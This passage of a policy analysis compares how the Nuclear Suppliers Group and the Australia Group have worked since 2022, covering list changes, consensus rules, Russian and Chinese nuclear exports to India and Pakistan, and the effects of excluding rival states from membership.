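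Members agreed on another public document during these years, even though they disagree on how to describe the war. The document is a long description of the group's history and rules, which the IAEA circulates. The IAEA issued one revision on 28 July 2022, weeks after the plenary that produced no statement, and the next on 7 May 2026 as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Tropepi told the review conference that the latest revision was meant to reflect "factual outcomes".

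The missing statements have no direct effect on export licences, but they make the group harder for outsiders to understand. This matters because many non-members copy its rules and developing countries have long suspected it of restricting their access to nuclear technology. Before the Buenos Aires plenary, the European Leadership Network (2023), a security policy organisation, urged members to become more open and do more outreach to other countries. Reitmann says some governments resist greater openness.

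### List changes since 2022

At the same 2023 plenary, the members changed both control lists. To the trigger list, they added three processes for producing heavy water or restoring its purity, and columns packed with a catalyst for exchanging hydrogen isotopes. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and such reactors can produce plutonium for weapons. The members also clarified that the controls on heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite apply when the material is for use in a reactor.

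In 2023 the members amended three entries on the dual-use list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) gives the old text, the new text and the reason for each change. The most important change is probably the one to composite tubes, which can be used as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In a review between 2010 and 2013, the members had raised the maximum diameter of the centrifuges on the trigger list from 400 to 650 millimetres, but the dual-use entry for tubes still stopped at 400. For about ten years, that entry did not cover a general-purpose tube 500 millimetres wide, even though it was the right size for a controlled centrifuge. The 2023 change closed this gap and limited the entry to tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres, so that it would not cover heavier industrial tubes.

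The second change narrowed a control on platinum-coated catalysts to those treated to repel water, which are used to make heavy water or recover tritium. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that can increase the yield of a nuclear weapon. The third change applied to columns that separate hydrogen isotopes at very low temperatures. It moved the range of design pressures under control from 0.5 to 5 megapascals down to 0.1 to 1. This added low-pressure columns and released some high-pressure ones, to match newer ways of producing heavy water.

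Tropepi reports further list changes after the 2024 and 2025 plenaries. The European Studies Unit's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2024) recorded a new version of the dual-use list in July 2024. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes one amendment in 2025, to the entry for turboexpanders, which cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine. The members lowered the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines operate and extended the entry to machines that use helium.

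The known totals for the dual-use list are therefore three amended entries in 2023 and one in 2025. These are too few to show a trend, and no comparable count exists for the years before 2022. Counts taken from American rules refer to entries in a national list that is organised differently. Almost any later year would also show few changes compared with the period from 2010 to 2013, when the group completely revised both lists.

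These small changes matter because a buyer who knows the limits in a control list can order a part just outside them, as the centrifuge tubes show. A reluctant member can also accept them easily, because each affects a narrow range of goods, some relax controls as well as tighten them, and every government can still grant a licence for a listed item. While chairing the group for South Africa in 2024 and 2025, Mabhongo called it "a technical body" in *Chair's Corner*, which fairly describes what it has managed to decide recently. Tropepi's account of the years since 2022 contains no new condition of supply.

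The group came closest to one in 2024, when members endorsed a five-year review of the enrichment rules. The review covered changes in technology and commercial practice and concluded that paragraph 7(c), part of the special arrangements for exporting enrichment plants, needed no change. Even that conclusion required members to agree, but it created no new obligations. If they had failed to agree, the paragraph would have stayed as it was.

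### The enrichment and reprocessing rules of 2011

The rules they reviewed had taken seven years to negotiate. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel by raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can also make uranium for bombs. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. The 1978 guidelines called for suppliers to show restraint in selling either technology but set no precise conditions for a sale.

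In February 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network for selling centrifuge technology, President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. The ban would have divided the world permanently into states with the technology and states without it. Canada, a major uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own uranium. Other members preferred a list of criteria that any buyer could in principle meet, and the United States eventually accepted this. The members had a nearly complete draft by November 2008.

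It then took more than two and a half years to settle the rest. Argentina and Brazil opposed making supply conditional on an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities. Brazil in particular refused to sign one. Turkey objected to vague criteria about regional stability, which suppliers could have used to refuse it technology because of its neighbours. South Africa also had reservations about restricting newcomers. Neither Russia nor China appears to have been the main obstacle.

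The members reached agreement in June 2011, after the draft's supporters made concessions. The final text requires an Additional Protocol but accepts, for the time being, a regional system of accounting for nuclear material, which Argentina and Brazil already operated jointly. It omits the disputed regional criteria. Under the text, suppliers should also, as far as possible, sell enrichment plants in a form that the buyer can run but not copy.

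Russia and China had little reason to object to rules that made it harder for other states to acquire enrichment plants. Both already had such plants, so the rules did them little harm and protected a market in which they sold fuel. The least willing members were states that might one day want the technology. The voting model with eleven states ranks them by willingness in a fixed order, but in the Nuclear Suppliers Group the order depends on the subject, so a state that is generally a rival may readily accept a rule that an ally blocks.

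An ally also caused the longest delay in the group's history. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) used newly released archives to argue that the group created in the 1970s was incomplete and became functional only in the 1990s. Stewart traces the delay to France, which had long refused to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply and accepted them only in 1991. The group adopted the requirement the next year, with Russia as a member.

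The group adopted other substantial rules while rivals were members. In 2004 the members, including Russia, added catch-all controls to the guidelines at the same plenary where they agreed to admit China. In 2005, after China joined, they agreed on a procedure for suspending nuclear transfers to countries that break their safeguards agreements. The presence of rivals therefore did not prevent significant new rules before 2011, although consensus among a varied membership is slow even when relations are fairly good. Relations between Russia and the Western members have worsened greatly since, so this record is weaker evidence of what the group could agree on now.

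### The claim of paralysis and ways round a veto

Critics of the supplier groups that include Russia have questioned whether they can survive their political blockages. "Paralysis" describes the Nuclear Suppliers Group's handling of membership well, but not its work on the control lists. The decline in information sharing, which requires no vote, is more worrying. Reitmann reports that members share less as geopolitical tensions grow, because governments see little reason to give sensitive material to competitors. Even if members agreed fully on the lists, licensing officers who know less about refused sales and suspicious buyers would apply the guidelines less consistently, and buyers could exploit the differences.

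Commercial concerns can also block consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency would like to see members' notices of refused exports, which could help it detect secret nuclear programmes. Members have not agreed to share the notices because some worry about the security of the business information they contain.

Governments that support a blocked rule can apply it themselves. In July 2009 the G8, a forum of large economies that then included Russia, agreed to apply the November 2008 draft on enrichment and reprocessing nationally while the wider negotiations continued. This worked reasonably well because the G8 included most of the states able to sell the technology. For goods with more suppliers, a government that applies a rule early may lose business to one that waits. States outside the smaller group may also resent a rule they did not help write.

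Some former officials and researchers, mostly American, have proposed a fifth supplier group made up of like-minded states. It could adopt stricter rules without Russia's consent and share intelligence more freely. For nuclear goods, the drawback is that buyers could turn to Russia and China, which both build and export reactors. The new group could supplement the Nuclear Suppliers Group instead of replacing it, but its members might then put less effort into the older group, and Russia and China might feel less bound by the existing guidelines. A new group would also support the complaint by China and several developing states at the United Nations that export controls unfairly restrict peaceful trade.

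Majority voting would remove the veto more directly, but the members would first have to adopt it by consensus, and a government that expected to lose votes would have little reason to agree. Even then, the group could not make a government apply a rule it had voted against, because the guidelines are only politically binding and the group does not verify that governments apply them. An outvoted Russia or China could go on licensing the disputed export despite the stricter rule.

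## Whether membership restrained Russian and Chinese nuclear exports

As the earlier model showed, a rival's good record as a member justifies admitting it only if it would have been less careful outside the group. Membership can make a state more careful in two ways. The state may tighten its rules to get in, and it may keep applying them afterwards, when the other members can no longer threaten to keep it out. But the group deserves no credit when a state restricts its exports for its own reasons, such as fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour.

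The rule on full-scope safeguards is the easiest to test, because a reactor sale is hard to hide. But most sales reveal little about whether membership restrained the supplier, because a country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has already agreed to inspection of all its nuclear material. Suppliers lose business under the rule only with the few states outside the treaty. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, counted four: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed and later withdrew. Russia wanted to sell to India, and China to Pakistan.

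### National rules before and after joining

China issued regulations on nuclear exports and on dual-use nuclear goods in the 1990s, before it applied to join the group. After joining in 2004, it amended them to add the full-scope safeguards condition and catch-all controls, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The timing suggests that membership produced these changes.

China might have made some of these changes without joining, since it also wrote strict rules in fields where it belonged to no export-control group. *Bridging the gap* (Huang 2012), a study published by the British government, found that China's 2002 missile regulations already contained catch-all controls and were in some respects stricter than the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The study attributes China's tighter controls to concern for its reputation and to foreign pressure, including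 sanctions on Chinese companies. Hope of membership may also have played a part, because China applied to join the missile regime in 2004. The full-scope safeguards condition is easier to credit to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because it came from the group's guidelines and not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Huang also found that enforcement lagged behind the written rules, a weakness that Chinese officials acknowledged in private. A change in regulations is therefore only a first sign of restraint.

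Russia tightened its national rules and then loosened them while it was a member. In 1992, the year the group adopted the full-scope requirement, President Boris Yeltsin signed a decree against nuclear exports to countries that did not meet it. President Vladimir Putin amended the decree on 7 May 2000. *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment* (Rice, 2000) described the amendment as setting conditions for such exports. The Acronym Institute's *Putin Relaxes Nuclear Material Export Requirement, Eyes Contracts with India* (2000) relayed a Washington Post report that the amendment lifted the ban. These accounts are compatible if Russia ended a flat ban but allowed the exports only under certain conditions. A spokesman for Russia's atomic energy ministry said that the new decree expanded the country's export possibilities and that the government had in mind a contract for two reactors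 in India.

### Russian reactors and fuel for India

McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* calls the two exceptions to the full-scope requirement significant loopholes. The "grandfather clause" exempts supply commitments that existed when the group adopted the requirement. The other exception lets members supply a state without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, if the export is essential to the safe operation of an existing facility and inspectors have access to that facility. Russia used both exceptions to sell to India.

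Russia relied on the grandfather clause for two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, which the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to build. Wagner (2000) reported in *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord* that the two governments had reached an understanding in 1988 but had signed no official agreement and exchanged no money. McGoldrick says there was an agreement, but only a general framework that committed nobody to supply anything. On either account, Russia lacked what the clause required. Hibbs (2017) adds in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the United States asked to see a commercial contract from before 1992 and that Russia did not produce one. Russia and India concluded the deal on 6 November 2001 over American objections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, India Conclude Nuclear Reactor Deal*.

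Russia also used the safety exception to justify supplying fuel. In August 2000 it agreed to supply low-enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur, in western India, saying that the reactors needed it to operate safely. The United States had built them and supplied their fuel until 1980. A US official told Wagner that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the exception. Russia's argument was weak, since an operator that runs short of fuel can normally shut a reactor down.

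In December 2000, the other members discussed Russia's plan to supply uranium fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. An "overwhelming majority" expressed strong concerns and regarded the shipment as inconsistent with Russia's commitments, according to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker 2001). Russia shipped the fuel anyway in February 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* notes that the Tarapur reactors had been under international safeguards since 1994. The uranium was therefore open to inspection. The objection was that India could get foreign fuel for its civilian reactors while it kept other facilities closed to inspectors and made weapons.

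Russia suspended the supply in 2004. This is the best sign in the episode that the other members' disapproval had some effect, although Moscow may have had other reasons. In July 2005 the United States announced that it would itself seek nuclear trade with India, and in the same joint statement it dropped its objection to fuelling Tarapur, as the Arms Control Association later reported. Russia's restraint ended in 2006, when it invoked the safety exception again. Rediff quoted India's foreign ministry as saying that India needed "urgent and limited supplies" to keep the plant running safely.

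Washington asked Russia to delay the fuel but now had little standing to complain. Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply n fuel for India* quotes Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, as saying that the US-India deal had "pretty much neutralized" America's ability to block such shipments. Hibbs reports little opposition from other members this time. Nearly all of them had rejected the same legal argument when Russia made it in 2001, so the different reaction had more to do with American policy than with the argument's merits.

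### The 2008 exemption for India

The United States needed both a bilateral agreement and a change in the group's rules before American companies could sell reactors to India. American officials first considered asking for general criteria for buyers outside the treaty. But the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell to India, eventually insisted on an exception for India alone. The reluctant members gave way, and the group granted the exemption, which NTI dates to 6 September 2008.

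The motives were partly commercial and partly strategic. Hibbs mentions a later outline deal for Westinghouse, an American reactor company, to build six reactors in India, which may have been worth more than $20 billion. From 2006, some American participants and strategists said openly that the arrangement was meant to offset China's growing power. The United States therefore treated a non-proliferation rule as something it could trade for an ally against a rival, much as critics accuse Russia and China of doing.

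The United States asked for permission, which any member could have refused, whereas Russia had relied on its own reading of the rules. But the exemption did more damage to the rule than a shipment of fuel could, because it opened the whole Indian market to every member. McGoldrick, who criticises all three countries, considers the American action neither the first assault on the rule nor the worst. He argues that members together gave India and Pakistan the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without its obligations.

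This weakens one argument for a like-minded club. The earlier model assumed that like-minded states apply every control they agree to, but the leading Western member, supported by France, preferred a large sale to a friendly country to following the rule. A group without Russia and China would have faced the same temptation and might have granted the exemption sooner.

### Chinese reactors in Pakistan

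China had a 1991 cooperation agreement with Pakistan. When it joined the group in 2004, it submitted a declaration of existing projects that listed a 300-megawatt reactor it had already supplied at Chashma, in Punjab province, and a 325-megawatt reactor it had just agreed to build there. It said it would keep supplying fuel for both. McGoldrick doubts that even the second reactor qualified under the grandfather clause, since the 1991 agreement was reportedly another general framework with no commitment to supply reactors at Chashma. But the other members at least knew from the declaration what to expect, and it listed no further reactors.

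In 2010 China announced two more reactors, Chashma 3 and 4, and said that the 1991 framework agreement covered them. The United States replied that the reactors fell outside the 2004 declaration and would violate the commitments China had made on joining. China gave the other members no evidence of an earlier contract. Its claim is hard to defend, because if the framework agreement could cover any reactor the two countries later planned, the full-scope requirement would never apply to their trade.

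China seems to have planned the sales well before it announced them. According to Hibbs, Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China intended to export more reactors but would wait until the US-India agreement had gone through. The exemption for India therefore did not give China the idea, though it probably made the sales easier to defend. China also had its own reasons to sell, since its main nuclear company wanted a record of building reactors abroad and Pakistan offered access to ports on the Arabian Sea.

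The other members never agreed on a response. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) describes a workshop in Brussels in May 2011 at which some participants thought that stopping a small amount of trade did not justify the negotiations needed to set criteria for a Pakistani exemption. McGoldrick wanted members to press China to request an exemption, which they would then refuse. China had little reason to ask, since a request would have conceded that the rule applied. The group also has no procedure for settling such disputes or expelling a member. By 2017 members no longer actively pursued the matter at their meetings, although the United States still contested China's claim.

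China has continued to build reactors in Pakistan and has now sold it five that China's 2004 declaration did not mention: Chashma 3, 4 and 5 and Karachi 2 and 3. The two Karachi units were the first exports of the Hualong One, China's own large reactor design. In June 2023 Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion deal for a third Hualong One, the 1,200-megawatt Chashma 5. Builders had installed the inner dome of its containment building by 11 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026).

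China probably would not have sold Pakistan much more from outside the group. Membership obliged China to offer a legal argument for the sales and may have affected when it announced them, but the reactors went ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the group, required China to place the reactors themselves under inspection.

### Sales that kept to the rules

The record on enrichment and reprocessing is much better, and these technologies matter more for weapons than power reactors do. McGoldrick, writing shortly before the group tightened its enrichment rules in 2011, said that no member had transferred either technology since the 1970s to a state that did not already have such plants. NTI finds that members apply full-scope safeguards except in the trade with India and Pakistan. Officials from member governments told Hibbs they were broadly confident that no supplier in the group, including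 Russia and China, would knowingly approve exporting trigger-list items to a country seeking nuclear weapons.

Russia has also offered reactors on terms that leave the buyer with little control over sensitive technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes a model that Russia introduced in 2010, in which it builds, owns and operates the plant, supplies the fuel and deals with the waste. Turkey signed such a contract. By 2019, China had not indicated whether it would ask its customers for similar terms.

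These practices probably owe more to Russia's own interests than to membership. In December 1967, eight years before the group first met, the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it import Soviet fuel and return the used fuel, which contains plutonium. The Soviets had helped China's nuclear programme from 1955, but as Mao Zedong's ambitions alarmed them, they refused it weapon designs in 1959 and ended the cooperation in 1961. Strict fuel terms can also be profitable, because a supplier that keeps control of the fuel earns money from it for decades.

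Sales that Russia or China gave up because of the guidelines would be stronger evidence, but governments rarely publicise them, and members share their refusal notices in confidence. The public record may therefore understate the group's effect, particularly on dual-use goods, where a licensing office can stop a purchase without anyone outside government knowing.

### Supplier competition and the spread of weapons

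Gheorghe makes the broadest case that including a rival matters. She argues that when many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against each other to get a lower price, a better product and looser conditions. With ten suppliers, for example, a buyer can choose 210 different groups of four to compete against each other. The great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel that refuses to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants and requires safeguards on everything else.

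In this theory, whether great powers can impose a cartel depends on how many there are and how intense their rivalry is. A single great power can do it most easily, and two can do it if their rivalry is mild. It is hardest with several great powers in intense rivalry, because each has reasons to undermine the others and any of them can block a decision.

To test this, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared the number of suppliers and transfers in each of three periods with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons. The last column below divides the length of each period by the number of states that acquired weapons in it.

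| Period | Great powers | States that acquired weapons | Years per new nuclear state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivalry | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 24 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total stayed at nine.

India benefited from competition among nuclear suppliers before they formed a cartel. In 1955 the head of its nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to supply a research reactor, and Indian officials left the Americans guessing about what the Soviets had offered. Britain provided a reactor design, and Canada supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States offered heavy water for the Canadian reactor and helped with the reprocessing plant that extracted the plutonium.

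South Korea tried something similar too late, seeking reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France in the early 1970s. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation and threatened to end all nuclear trade with South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

Gheorghe's argument also depends on Soviet cooperation, and Hibbs gives examples of it from the Cold War. The superpowers shared intelligence about South Africa's weapons programme. Both pursued a West German exporter who was diverting Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan, and the Soviet Union then cracked down on officials who had kept shipments just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold at which controls applied. An American participant recalled an understanding that both sides would "keep our politics out" of the group. But the group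 held no meetings between 1978 and 1991, so the superpowers did much of this without its help. It gave them common guidelines, but they cooperated mainly because both feared the emergence of new nuclear states.

The counts are also less striking than they look. Gheorghe's list of eight nuclear states whose programmes drew on the market leaves out the United States and Britain. Without those two, the first period has five new nuclear states in 30 years, or one every six years, which is not very different from one every eight. The contrast with the years after 1990 remains, but it is based on a handful of cases.

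Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the decline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agreements around it grew stronger over the same decades, regardless of the balance of power. Suppliers also did not fully understand in the 1950s which exports were dangerous, and they learned from India's nuclear test. Either could explain the drop in sensitive sales without any change in relations between the superpowers.

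Verdier's idea of adding tailored deals to common terms suggests another explanation, that the superpowers won over difficult countries one at a time with security guarantees and threats. South Korea fits this well. The United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. The other suppliers it had to persuade, France and Canada, were its allies. Soviet cooperation played no obvious part in the outcome.

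Romania is a harder case for the theory than Gheorghe allows. In 1978 it bought "hot cells", shielded chambers for extracting plutonium from used fuel, from a French company. France had been a member of the group since it formed three years earlier. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract some plutonium in 1985. A like-minded state therefore supplied the most sensitive part of the programme, although the group did make it harder for Romania to go further. The programme ended after the revolution of 1989.

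Gheorghe's theory supports including a rival only conditionally. It holds that a working cartel depends on tolerable relations between the great powers, so membership by itself would not restrain Russia and China once the rivalry became intense. She predicts that proliferation will rise sharply as American dominance fades, and gives Saudi Arabia as an example of a buyer that could turn to China if Russia and the United States set strict terms. Her later book, *Market of Doom*, repeats the warning and extends the history to countries such as Brazil and Iraq. In 2020, Early thought it would take another 10 to 20 years to judge the prediction.

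### Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, a supplier outside the group. Gheorghe sees this as evidence that the cartel worked, because the two countries had to go outside it. The transfers also show how much damage one outside supplier can do, which is the best reason to include every capable supplier.

The best-documented Russian nuclear export to Iran is the power reactor at Bushehr, which began supplying electricity in 2011. Iran was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted full-scope safeguards, so the guidelines did not forbid the sale. In his 2001 statement, Reeker also accused Russia of "sensitive nuclear assistance" to Iran, but did not say what the assistance was.

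Public evidence points to an intention by Russia and North Korea to cooperate on nuclear energy. The partnership treaty they signed in June 2024 lists peaceful nuclear energy among the fields for joint work. In September 2025 South Korean newspapers reported that Russia had supplied reactor modules for a submarine, but officials in Seoul did not confirm this at the time. North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not accept full-scope safeguards, so a reactor transfer would be a much clearer breach of the guidelines than the fuel for Tarapur, and Russia could not cite an old contract or safety clause to excuse it.

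Proof of such a transfer would not show that Russia would have behaved better outside the group. Hibbs notes that United Nations sanctions on North Korea refer to the group's control lists. A political commitment would hardly stop a government willing to break those binding rules. But proof would make Russia's membership worse for the other members, because their notices of refused sales would go to a government that was supplying one of the countries they most want to stop. Even unproven suspicion gives them a reason to share less, and if they do, they benefit less from Russia's membership even if its other exports stay within the rules.

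## What the Australia Group gains from having no rival members

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group who suspect Russia of helping North Korea must either raise their suspicions in front of Russian officials or discuss them elsewhere. The Australia Group's members can discuss Russia without its officials present, and their public statements have criticised it every year since 2022. This freedom is the clearest benefit of leaving rivals out. It is harder to show that the narrower membership has produced better control lists, and the group has been slow to reform itself or admit new states.

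### How the group meets and decides

Australia chairs the group permanently, its foreign ministry runs a small secretariat, and other Australian agencies chair the technical meetings. The other supplier groups share such jobs among their members. Brockmann reports that these groups have struggled to find volunteers or agree on candidates, and that their chairs often take on only what they can pursue within a year.

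The members hold a plenary each year, usually in Paris, and normally meet once more between plenaries. Licensing and policy officials discuss list changes in the Implementation Meeting, which also decides by consensus. Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Consultative Group, it can usually settle a change without the plenary's approval.

Members can also change the lists between meetings through a silence procedure like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. In 2021 they used it to control software for machines that assemble DNA and other nucleic acids from digital sequence data, according to Visual Compliance's *Commerce Control List Expansion of Controls on Certain Biological Equipment Software* (2021). Groups with rival members can have such a procedure too, but it is more useful where members seldom want to object.

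If a rival joined, the meetings on intelligence and enforcement would change most. In the Information Exchange, governments present assessments of particular countries and of trends in illicit buying. In the Enforcement Exchange, customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers discuss cases. An account of how investigators caught a buyer helps officers elsewhere spot the same methods, but it would also help the buyer avoid detection next time. Brockmann notes that China and Russia have faced accusations of using illicit methods to obtain dual-use technology for weapons programmes. If either attended, members would probably leave out the most useful details. The earlier model of the two designs ignored shared intelligence, which in this case favours the club. Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much members share.

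### Why Russia and China would struggle to join

A country that wants to join first sends the chair a note expressing interest. Members decide through a silence procedure whether to consider an application, so one objection can hold up the process before the country prepares a formal application. If they agree, the chair requests that application, which describes the country's export laws and policy. Members examine it, question the applicant and decide by consensus. The Australia Group's *Membership* page lists the criteria and states that the group makes no exceptions.

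Russia and China could meet several of the criteria if they wished. An applicant must make, export or tranship controlled items, which both do. It must also adopt the guidelines, control everything on the lists and punish violations. A government can do this by changing and enforcing its laws, and China changed its regulations when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Russia's main obstacle to joining is the requirement to be a party "in good standing" to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes this as proven compliance with both. The published criteria do not define good standing, so each member can judge for itself whether an applicant qualifies. Members include Ukraine and Britain, where the nerve agent Novichok killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, in 2018.

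The public case against China on this point is weaker. The group's plenary statements from 2022 to 2026 do not list China among the countries whose chemical or biological activities worry members, although the lists are not exhaustive. Trust would be the greater difficulty for China. An applicant must set up channels for exchanging confidential information and agree to participate in a way that makes the group more effective. Existing members would have to be willing to share such information with China.

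China's diplomacy gives Australia Group members reasons for doubt. China sponsored United Nations resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and many governments took them as criticism of the supplier groups. According to Brockmann, every Australia Group state voted against the resolutions or abstained. China could rewrite its export laws to satisfy the other membership criteria, but that would not make the United States or Japan willing to share intelligence with it.

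### Statements that name Russia

After each plenary, the chair publishes a statement. It is formally the chair's own, so the group can publish something even if members disagree over the wording. Brockmann says that in practice members have always agreed on the statement.

The Australia Group's language about Russia has hardened since the invasion of Ukraine. The Australia Group (2022) discussed the threat that Russia would use chemical or biological weapons, and expressed concern at Russia's unsubstantiated claims that Ukraine and the United States had such weapons programmes. The Australia Group (2023) strongly condemned the claims, and the Australia Group (2024) strongly condemned the threat too. But the countries the group named in those years for their own proliferation activities were Iran and North Korea, with Syria added in 2024.

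In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) named Russia alongside Iran and North Korea. It no longer named Syria, whose new government had promised to eliminate the old regime's chemical weapons. The group named Russia again in June 2026, and members expressed concern at the country's alleged involvement in the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. They said that the use of chemical agents against people such as Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter reflected "a historical pattern by Russia". They also called on all states, including Russia, to comply with both conventions.

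Members were more careful about the use of chemicals on the battlefield. They deplored the confirmed use of riot control agents against Ukraine and the alleged use of chloropicrin, a choking agent, but did not say who had used them. They asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, to identify those responsible for using chemical weapons.

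If Russia belonged to the Australia Group, it could refuse any text that attributed these views to the participants. Australia could still criticise Russia in its own name, but it doesn't need a supplier group to do that. South Africa's 2025 statement on the Nuclear Suppliers Group plenary, which named no country of concern, is closer to what a chair can say for a group that includes Russia.

Russia's absence also lets members target it with export controls. At the plenaries from 2022 to 2024, they discussed how they were tightening controls on exports of sensitive goods in response to Russian threats and looked for ways to coordinate further. Russia would have been unlikely to help with that as a member. The group's statements have less practical effect. In 2025 and 2026, members urged all countries to control chloropicrin exports strictly. The request isn't binding, but it gives officials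 outside the group a warning that 42 governments support.

These governments do not agree about Russia in general. India buys reactors from Russia and abstained on all three of China's resolutions, but it did not block the statements. Members of a like-minded club may therefore need to share only a fairly narrow set of aims, in this case opposition to chemical and biological weapons. India may also have found the criticism easier to accept because the statements formally come from the chair.

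### List changes since 2022

American regulations give the most detailed public record of the group's list changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions from 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) covers the 2022 changes, and the bureau's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) covers those from the next two years.

| Year | Added | Removed or narrowed | Main clarifications |
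|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four types of marine toxin | Cholera toxin removed | Controls on the genes of listed viruses also cover the products of those genes |
| 2023 | Dipropylamine, a precursor; neosaxitoxin, a nerve toxin | Botulinum toxins narrowed to those that attack nerves | How to measure the sensitivity of toxic gas monitors |
| 2024 | Single-use centrifugal separators; automated peptide synthesizers | – | – |

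The 2025 statement reports further new items and the 2026 statement reports updates, but neither specifies them. The chemical equipment list is dated 12 March 2026, between a January meeting in Prague and the June plenary, so members probably changed it without waiting for the plenary. At the plenary, they also discussed artificial intelligence and noted its benefits and risks.

In 2020 the Australia Group's members added 24 precursors to their control list, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds Australia Group Decisions to Commerce Control List* (2020). They left off dipropylamine, which is useful for making some of those precursors, so a buyer could have ordered it and made a controlled chemical at home. The members closed this gap three years later by adding dipropylamine. They also removed cholera toxin from the list. Medical researchers were using it more and more, and it had little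 value as a weapon, so members decided that controlling it was no longer worth the burden.

The control on peptide synthesizers shows how long agreement can take even without a rival. These machines link amino acids into chains, and newer ones can make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most protein toxins on the list are longer, averaging about 300, but the machines are improving. The United States first asked for public comments on a control in September 2022, and the group agreed to one 21 months later, in June 2024. It covers only automated machines that can make at least one millimole of peptide. American officials expected it to lead to about 40 licence applications a year.

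Members then had to write the changes into national law. The American rule of December 2024 included the clarification on gas monitors that the group had agreed on in February 2023. Like-minded membership does not shorten this delay, which also affects the nuclear lists.

Neither group has clearly made more changes to its lists. The Australia Group made four changes in 2023, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made at least as many to its two lists that year. Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four groups in agreeing on list changes. It is known to have made additions every year from 2022 to 2025, which fits that view.

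The counts show that both groups kept working after the invasion, but not which has kept up better with technology. Biotechnology probably changes faster than nuclear equipment, so the Australia Group should have more to add. A single toxin also counts as one addition, the same as a whole class of machines. Most importantly, the counts leave out any proposal that Russia or China may have blocked.

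The contrast is sharper for the years before the war. The Australia Group added its 24 precursors in 2020 and the software control in 2021, when the pandemic prevented in-person plenaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* shows that the American rule of August 2023 included no Nuclear Suppliers Group decisions made between June 2019 and June 2022. The difference is probably due to the Australia Group's ability to make decisions in online meetings and by treating silence as consent. The war cannot explain a gap that began in 2019. This record does not support a difference as wide as the one in the earlier model's example.

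### Slow reform and few new members

In June 2025, Brockmann found that the Australia Group had carried out no major reform in ten years, despite calls for one as the chemical and biotechnology industries spread to more countries. Some analysts had expected a group of like-minded states to produce results more often. In its plenary statement that July, the group reported progress on revising "key AG policies" but did not name them.

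Brockmann gives several possible reasons for the slow pace. The group decides by consensus, meets at most twice a year, and gets little attention from senior politicians. Its members also compete commercially, so a government may hesitate to restrict a new technology if its own companies hope to sell it or if buyers could get it elsewhere. Leaving Russia and China out does not remove these motives.

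The Australia Group has also grown slowly, admitting only Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018 since Croatia joined in 2007. The pool of candidates should have grown, because a 2004 Security Council resolution obliged every state to have export controls. Brockmann mentions Singapore and the Philippines as countries that could plausibly apply or become adherents. In 2024 the members welcomed "current and potential future membership applications", but no country had joined by June 2026. It is unclear whether a member was blocking an applicant or the applicants did not meet the criteria. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted no countries since 2013, while the Australia Group has admitted only India since then.

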